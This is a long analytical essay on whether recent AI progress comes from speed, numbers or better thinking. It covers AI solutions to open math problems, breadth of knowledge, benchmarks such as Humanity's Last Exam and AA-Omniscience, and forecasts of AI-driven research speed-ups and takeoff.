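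People can check AI answers to research problems, but slowly. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems, seven of which got a passing grade. Grading OpenAI's October release with three mathematicians per problem would take more than 1,100 mathematicians.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and argue that proofs nobody understands are pollution. In their view, mathematicians make a theorem part of shared knowledge by reading, criticising and absorbing it, and a flood of manuscripts uses up the attention this takes. Their concern about attention seems justified, but calling the October results noise goes too far, since specialists had drawn insights from the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees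 "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects that people who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them.

### Whether the successes come from search or better thinking

The October release is the best evidence that models don't succeed by search alone. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per human working day, 1 million to 20 million tokens equal 4 to 83 working days of thought. Specialists had almost certainly spent longer than that on many of these problems. Leech and colleagues point out that three hours of computing also rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used for earlier results. So neither long thinking nor large numbers of agents can explain how the model solved a typical problem on the list.

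They do help to explain how the model solved so many problems. It failed on nine out of ten, and those it solved may have been easier than their reputation suggested. A mathematician who spent a month on each of the 4,000 problems would probably find some easy ones too, but working through them all would take 333 years.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, wrote about as fast as its successors, and could already run as a very large number of copies. But according to Williams, no language model resolved even a somewhat famous open problem until May 2026. Speed and numbers changed too little in those nine months to explain this progress, so the models themselves must have become much better at mathematics. This doesn't show whether they think better than people, because they may have started far behind.

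Other successes relied more on search. In August Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, proving that at least 67.2% of certain key values lie where the hypothesis places all of them. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and handed the vetting to 60 other Claude agents. A mathematician testing one idea a week would need more than 12 years to try 650. This looks like work that people could have done with enough time and patience.

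Experts who have studied the proofs mostly describe human ideas that AI extended or combined. Tao writes that the new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, follows one of the routes experts expected to work. In a September post, he wrote that an earlier result on fluids, also with significant AI input, pushed an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa further than before. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in the "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated October problems. Models are trained on far more mathematics than any one person could read, which gives them more tricks to draw on, so knowledge probably explains part of what looks like creativity.

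An OpenAI model used advanced number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The number theorist Arul Shankar said this showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas", as Physics World reports. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers noted that the model had used highly non-trivial mathematics produced by people, but thought that no human deserved credit for the solution. Most great human proofs also rely on earlier work, so a model's use of known mathematics is poor evidence against its thinking better than people.

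A fairer comparison would start with an estimate of how long people would need, made before any AI tries the problem. For the Open Problems part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, experts estimated how long they would have to work full time for a reasonable chance of solving each problem. Their answers range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Before the October release, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, and it may well do much better now. Even a perfect score would be consistent with the speed explanation, because the experts think they could solve these problems themselves within ten years.

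Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake and turned out to be brilliant. Go players could study that move and see why it worked. The case for better thinking will be much stronger if mathematicians can likewise extract a short, surprising argument from the proof's 17 million lines. If they find mostly routine steps, persistence will look like the better explanation.

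## Breadth of knowledge as a separate advantage

Some of what looks like creativity in AI's recent proofs may be knowledge. A single instance of a leading model has working knowledge of medicine, law, number theory, Biblical Hebrew and most other academic subjects. No person has ever had that range, and the model can apply all of it to one problem without a team.

Breadth doesn't fit neatly into any of Bostrom's three forms. A very fast thinker who has never studied chemistry still has to learn it. Copying a thinker doesn't add breadth, because a million copies start with the same knowledge as one. Breadth could count as a kind of quality, but people with excellent memories don't always reason well. A university has similar breadth, but its specialists have to find out who knows what and explain it to each other.

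A person reading 8 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, would need nearly 60,000 years without pause to read 15 trillion tokens. At that speed, someone who reads for two hours a day for 60 years gets through about 1.3 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth as many.

Breadth matters most when a problem requires knowledge from several fields. Among 100 fields there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A person with two doctorates covers one pair, while a model covers all of these combinations, though often less deeply than a specialist would.

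A model can't retain everything in its training data, however. As plain text, 15 trillion tokens take up roughly 60,000 GB, compared with 500 GB for Kimi K2.6's weights. Training mostly preserves information that many documents repeat. A model can probably give the standard treatment for malaria but may be unable to give a measurement that appeared in a single paper.

### An exam no one person could pass

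Humanity's Last Exam tests recall and reasoning across dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it as a test at the frontier of human knowledge in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions. Examples from the University of Sydney (2026) include two that require unrelated expertise, translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports.

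Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% on the full exam, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half of them testing reasoning and half knowledge:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Both models did much worse on the knowledge questions, as we would expect if models lose rare facts during training. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.

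The original exam's answer key is unreliable. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions against published literature and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. If so, a scientist who knew everything would score only about 71% on them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. Among the questions that *HLE-Verified* (2026) flagged as problematic, it found that only about half had fully valid answers.

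The organisers probably made this worse by accepting only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes most of the sound questions but keeps nearly all the faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. About 21% of the remaining questions would then be faulty. HLE-Diamond should have fewer such errors, but small differences between scores on the original exam mean little.

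### Recall, and what the guessing rate counts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests recall more directly. It uses questions that software wrote from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

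In November 2025 the best accuracy on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test was 39%, shared by GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 56%, according to Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67% on a later version of the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, roughly double the best score a year ago. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the change of test shouldn't explain the improvement.

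Models are less good at recognising what they don't know. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It's easy to read this as the share of all answers that are wrong, but the definition is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The 59% rate covers only the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly. The model gave wrong answers to 59% of them and declined or gave partly right answers to the rest.

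The benchmark's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, makes it possible to work out the rest. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and Opus 5.5 has 48. Jackson and colleagues give accuracy and hallucination rates for the two older models here, which took the original test. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded scores:

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
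|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has less than half of Fable 5.2's hallucination rate but gives nearly twice as many wrong answers, because it answers far fewer questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2 on this test, so its 59% hallucination rate means at least 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. If Gemini 4 Argon answered only half the questions correctly, its 4% rate would mean two wrong answers per 100.

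Developers can reduce a model's guessing without reducing its knowledge. Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions they didn't get right. This rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Progress isn't steady, though, since the rate was higher for GPT-6.2 Astra and rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

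In ordinary use a model can often look facts up, which makes gaps in its memory less serious. But if it doesn't detect a gap, it may guess instead of searching. Jackson and colleagues add that knowledge makes searching more efficient, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing. Guessing also does the most damage outside the user's own field, where breadth should be most useful. A chemist will often spot a false claim about chemistry but may accept one about medieval law.

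### Understanding a field

Knowing facts about laboratory work is different from being able to explain why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

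Breadth alone can't explain that result, because each virologist answered questions only in familiar areas. The model appeared to have specialist knowledge in many areas. But the experts had limited time for each question, and a written test can't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

BrainBench tested whether models could predict results in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues took abstracts from recent papers and made a second version of each with a plausible but false result. Models and 171 neuroscientists had to pick the original. The models averaged 81% accuracy and the neuroscientists 63%.

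The researchers didn't ask the models for an opinion. They calculated how surprising each model found the two versions, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of each token)

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, so they must also have been using the background and methods.

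Later work makes it less clear that the models understood the science. Luo and colleagues trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, about as much text as the lifelong reader gets through in 60 years. It matched the human experts. Models the team trained on text with the characters in reverse order did about as well as those trained on normal text. Neuroscience papers evidently contain statistical patterns that predict many results, and people find it hard to absorb these patterns from so much reading.

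The method has also worked in AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. A system they trained for the task was right 64% of the time on language-processing ideas, compared with 49% for human experts. Leading models without that training did no better than chance, much like the models that compared safety proposals in TASTE. So broad reading doesn't automatically give a model good research judgment, even when the relevant patterns exist.

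### Patel's question

In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised so much human knowledge hadn't made discoveries by connecting pieces of it. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that a treatment for one condition ought to help with another.

People have made discoveries this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported that blood was unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Neither group of papers cited the other. Swanson, who wasn't a doctor, suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

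Amodei answered that models weren't yet skilled enough at putting facts together, and that further scaling would probably help. The writer Scott Alexander later argued that people also miss most of the connections among things they know, because knowing two facts is very different from thinking about them at the same moment. Someone can use two related words for decades without realising that they share a root, then find it obvious once somebody points it out.

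Gwern Branwen's 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming* suggested that models lack anything like the background thinking people do in the shower or on a walk. A model works on the question it is given and then stops. The essay proposed a program that would keep picking pairs of ideas from a model's memory, ask the model to look for a connection between them, and have a second model discard the boring connections.

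Such a search over a million facts would mean checking about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair and GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, that would cost about $5 billion. The largest AI companies could afford this, but sorting the results would be harder. If 500 pairs held a real discovery and the second model wrongly accepted one worthless pair in a million, people would have to find the 500 discoveries among 500,000 false leads.

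This makes Alexander's and Branwen's explanations look plausible for the early models. Amodei's explanation is compatible with both, since a more skilled model could identify which fields were likely to be relevant to a problem without trying every pair.

### Forgotten papers and borrowed tools

An early case came from Google's AI co-scientist, a system for proposing research hypotheses. In 2025 José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days its leading suggestion was that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, which his team had spent years establishing but hadn't yet published. The system had an earlier paper by the team that described the DNA using viral tails, so the step was smaller than it appeared. Penadés said the parts of the answer were already in the literature and the system had put them together.

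Mathematics has clearer examples. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers he didn't know about. His site listed a problem as "open" if he hadn't seen a solution, even if one had been published.

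The claim was wrong, but the searches were still useful. The solution to one problem was in a side remark in a paper Christian Pommerenke wrote more than 60 years ago. An ordinary search would probably have missed it, because neither the title nor the summary mentioned the problem. GPT-5 had to recognise that a passage in different notation answered the question.

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for another Erdős problem, number 281. A reader then pointed out that the result also followed from combining two theorems that were decades old, one of which Erdős had helped to prove. This supports Alexander's point, since the person best placed to see the connection apparently missed it. It also shows how hard it is to tell whether a result is new or was forgotten.

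The disproof of the unit distance conjecture went further, because it used number theory to answer a question about geometry. Few specialists in that kind of geometry would know enough number theory to try this. It is the sort of connection Patel had asked about. The people who judged the proof were experts in number theory.

Terence Tao has described AI as strong on breadth and human experts as strong on depth. A person may spend years on one problem and develop a feel for which approaches will fail, while a model can try standard tools from every field on thousands of problems. OpenAI's October release fits that description well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits it less well, because it seems to need a lot of difficult theory from a few related areas, and Alpöge chose the direction.

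Researchers could measure how much breadth contributes to an AI's proof by telling human experts which field it borrows from, without showing them the proof. If the experts could usually finish the argument within a few weeks, the model's main advantage would be finding the right field. If they still failed, better reasoning would be a more likely explanation. Mathematicians rarely get the chance to try this, because AI companies publish the whole proof at once.

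In nearly all of these cases, somebody had posed the problem. Patel was asking why models didn't notice connections nobody had told them to look for. Claude's discovery of the repeats beside an unusual enzyme comes closer to that, since it arose from a side investigation, but scientists had still chosen the database and the kind of enzyme. By 2026 models could clearly connect distant fields when they had a definite question, but there is much less evidence that they can do so without one.

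## Whether AI will be fast and numerous before it is better

In 2023 the researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that AI would change the world through huge amounts of mediocre or specialised thinking before it was broadly better than human experts. Others have since argued that the first expert-level AIs will be few and expensive, or that AI's abilities are too uneven to follow a single order. Some think the order hardly matters, because large numbers of automated researchers would soon build better AI. Each of these views fits only some of what happened in 2025 and 2026.

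### Numbers and speed first

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden estimates that the world could produce at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it could afford to train. Assuming there are 100,000 human AI researchers, that is 230 tokens for every second each researcher spends thinking. If progress simply adds up, the AIs would match the researchers' combined output once a token was worth 1/230 of a second of human thinking. Finnveden therefore argues that AI would overtake people at research while each piece of its thinking was still much weaker than theirs. It would make up the difference by thinking at great length, splitting problems into small parts and generating many solutions to choose from.

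This works only if quantity can replace quality, as Finnveden acknowledges. If it can't, he would expect people to dominate AI research until the models suddenly "get it" and overtake them by a huge margin. There was little sign of that in August 2025, when Greenblatt noted that much larger training runs had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. Mathematics in 2026 looks more like a sudden jump, since AI went from solving no famous open problems to solving dozens in little more than six months.

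Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" also has millions of fast copies, but he expects each to be smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields. Speed and numbers would then multiply an ability already at the top of the human range. But in a passage that Inference Magazine quotes, he expects biologists' next 50 to 100 years of progress to take 5 to 10 years, which is only a tenfold gain from millions of copies thinking 10 to 100 times faster than people.

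Much of what happened fits Finnveden's view. Hundreds of agents searched DNA databases for a day and gave people 19 reports to read, and programmers doubled their output with AI whose work still needed review. But the view didn't predict that a model would solve famous problems in about three hours of ordinary computing, without many copies working at once. Finnveden also expected people to find each step of an AI's work easy to follow, which was true of the quasi-Riemann proof but not of the 17 million lines that came after it.

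In a later review of the essay, Greenblatt pointed out that it had missed how much a model's answers can improve when it reasons for longer. He added that developers often just run many attempts and keep the best, which is fairly close to lots of mediocre thinking. Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps can also produce strong thinking, and that much of his argument therefore still holds. But he conceded that "many mediocre" AIs might be a misleading description. He also conceded that a long chain is slightly harder to supervise than many short ones, because a person can't judge a step in the middle without knowing what came before.

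### Quality first, but scarce

Greenblatt suggested the opposite order in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, where he estimated that long, costly reasoning might at first limit a developer to about 20,000 AI experts.

Greenblatt and Finnveden disagree most about whether better AIs will already exist when expert-level work is plentiful. Finnveden pictures the plentiful AIs as the best there are, while Greenblatt thinks a developer that can run millions of expert-level copies will already have a few AIs that are much better.

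The market of 2026 looks rather like Greenblatt's forecast, since the best models cost several times as much as slightly weaker ones. He was less accurate about how expensive the best work would be. By October, a typical result from OpenAI's list of solved problems cost less than a week of an expert's time, including failed attempts. High quality in mathematics was therefore scarce for a few months at most. But Greenblatt was writing about AI at least as good as top experts at everything in research and development. No model has reached that level, so his forecast could still prove right.

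### Too uneven for a single order

Finnveden himself doubted that many weak AIs would add up to something like a person. He thought AI might instead automate one task at a time, as in Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. Speed, numbers and quality would then arrive in a different order for different tasks. AI could be better than any expert at one job, fast but mediocre at another, and useless at a third. Inference Magazine cites an influential study that estimated four years between AI doing 20% of human tasks and doing all of them, so this uneven period might be short.

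The best evidence for this view comes from November 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis but Epoch AI found no model good enough for its staff's ordinary research tasks. Data from inside the AI companies also shows real work lagging far behind the AI 2027 scenario. According to Naam, the scenario's task lengths at an 80% success rate are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the scenario's between June and October.

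However, "uneven" fits almost any result unless somebody says which abilities will come first. A more testable version is that AI improves first at work a computer can check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, on tasks with verifiable answers. On TASTE's safety proposals, which nobody had yet carried out, models newer than Opus 5 scored close to chance. The more testable version predicts this contrast, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

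### How numbers could produce quality

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first building something else. *Superintelligence 5* explains that his three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. A million fast researchers of ordinary ability might never have an idea that requires a better mind, but they might be able to build that mind.

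How soon they could do so depends on how hard AI is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's formula:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much it resists improvement. Once AI reaches human level it adds to the effort itself, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Bostrom expected AI to be doing most of the work of improving itself within minutes to years of reaching human level. According to the notes, the argument doesn't hold.

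Human science suggests that recalcitrance rises. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. He blamed organisation, because scientists can't read most of one another's work. A physicist replied that the easy experiments run out. The first important paper on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed one flake and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable result needed two clean sheets with another material between them and wires in exact positions. AI copies could read far more papers than people, but they would run out of easy experiments too.

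In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out when the loop would speed up despite this, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Imagine a fixed stock of chips, with AIs doing all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling is harder to find. The result depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles:

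time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If r is 0.7, they take about 16, 22 and 29 months, so progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing. Eth and Davidson concluded from past data that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, but the calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

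### The stages in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes such a loop month by month at a fictional company called OpenBrain:

| Month in the scenario | What the AI can do | Copies | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments; matches a lower-ranking company scientist (25th percentile) in research taste | not given | 3 times normal |
| March 2027 | Beats the best human coder; still weak in research taste | 200,000, equal to 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed | 4 times |
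| June 2027 | Does most of the research; people still help with taste and planning | 250,000 | 10 times |
| End of 2027 | Beats all people at all tasks | about a million (Dean) | not given |

In this scenario, AI is fast, numerous and excellent at coding before it has good judgment. Research taste comes late because feedback takes longer and there is less data to train on. OpenBrain uses its many copies to improve quality by distilling their best work into the next model, much as AlphaGo Zero's developers trained its network on the results of its search. But the scenario's models have also become good at judging work with no clear right answer, which current models do badly.

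The loop isn't expected to run for ever in this scenario. In one example, AI makes research 100 times faster, so the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every 3.65 days instead of every year. After five to ten halvings, which would make training 32 to 1,000 times cheaper, progress runs into diminishing returns and physical limits.

### How the forecasts have moved

Around the start of 2026, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

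Their timelines then got shorter again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder arrives when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Commenting on the update, Greenblatt expected automated coding slightly sooner than Lifland did, but expected AI that beats top experts at nearly everything slightly later.

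In August the AI Futures Project based its preferred method on uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The AI Futures Project also made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms.

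Lifland and colleagues changed their minds in November because METR's report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of that by November below 4%. They now think AI will probably do AI research without human help by the end of 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecast moved from 2034 to a roughly even chance before 2028 in under a year. The milestones aren't identical, but the change shows how much these forecasts depend on a few pieces of evidence.

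### Whether experiments hold research back

Inference Magazine objects that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. A Google Gemini researcher guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. The magazine argues that if copies of an AI researcher have to take chips away from experiments, a company should run none until their ideas are better than those of its best people. On this view, AI has to be better than people before it is numerous, at least in AI research.

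Zero copies seems too few, since even an ordinary AI researcher can save compute by finding a mistake before an experiment starts. But the Gemini researcher's guess implies that extra researchers add little. If tenfold compute gives fivefold progress, progress grows roughly with compute to the power 0.7. If the remaining 0.3 is the exponent on research labour, a thousand times as much labour would make progress only about eight times as fast.

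*AI 2027* already allows for much of this. Its 50,000 top coders, working at 30 times human speed, make algorithmic progress only four times faster. When algorithms later improve ten times faster, overall progress is only about five times faster, because the supply of chips grows at the usual rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues also reply that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. This reply is good if the copies have better judgment than people, but weak if there are simply more of them.

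So far nobody has shown that the bottleneck is stopping progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests this is because Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more compute as AI made them more productive. In one of Greenblatt's models, twice the expected compute for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

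Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they believe. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that if even a sevenfold gain were real, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about that kind of trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a gain of about 1.3 times. The survey probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant.

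Those who think the order hardly matters predicted that AI would speed up its own development, and at Anthropic it probably has. Google DeepMind's year would have been harder for them to predict, since the company reported no significant speed-up in October, yet its public models caught up with much of the competition. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that help from AI isn't yet decisive.

Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, it may not soon be better than people at everything else. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence covers only AI research, while progress in other fields may depend on data that researchers can't produce inside an AI company. A million copies of an AI could test a new training method overnight, but they might have to wait years to find out whether a business strategy or a medical treatment worked.
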